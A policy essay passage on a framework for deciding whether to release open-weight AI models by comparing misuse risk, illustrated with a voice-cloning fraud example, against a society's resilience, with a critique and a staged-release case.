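If a resilient society suffers less from the same misuse, a developer can argue that it is safe to release a more dangerous model there. The framework by Tse and colleagues, which the AI safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published in 2026, builds this idea into its test for release. It estimates the risk from where people will use a model, who might misuse it and what a skilled user could make it do after removing its safeguards. It then compares that risk with what society can absorb, so a model that passes in a resilient society can fail in a more fragile one.

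The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a developer can't release open weights only to resilient societies. The test should therefore consider the least protected people the model is likely to affect, since an average would hide their vulnerability.

An important limit of the framework is that it refers to a society's resilience at the time of release. In the worked comparison, a free voice cloner doubles the attempts and raises the yearly loss to $2 million, or $1.2 million if banks hold suspicious payments. A developer who counts on banks' promise to hold payments expects the lower figure. If the banks start two years late, victims lose an extra $1.6 million, and nobody can withdraw the model. Resilience can also shrink after a release, such as when people forget a warning or a government cuts a budget.

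Even existing resilience is hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested", so a developer who wants to release a model can easily assume that they work. Z.AI releases open-weight models itself, so it has an interest in a test that is easy to pass. In other respects the framework is cautious. It sets a lower threshold for treating an ability as dangerous in open-weight models than in closed ones, and it calls for developers to suspend a release that crosses certain red lines.

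Özcan and colleagues would allow open release only when there is credible evidence that people can manage the risks, and would combine it with investment in public preparedness. Releasing a model in stages is one way to gather that evidence. According to the framework, Z.AI did this with its model GLM-5.3 in 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

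A developer following this approach would check, before releasing a voice cloner, whether banks in the countries most at risk already question unusual payments. It would not rely on code words that families might choose later.
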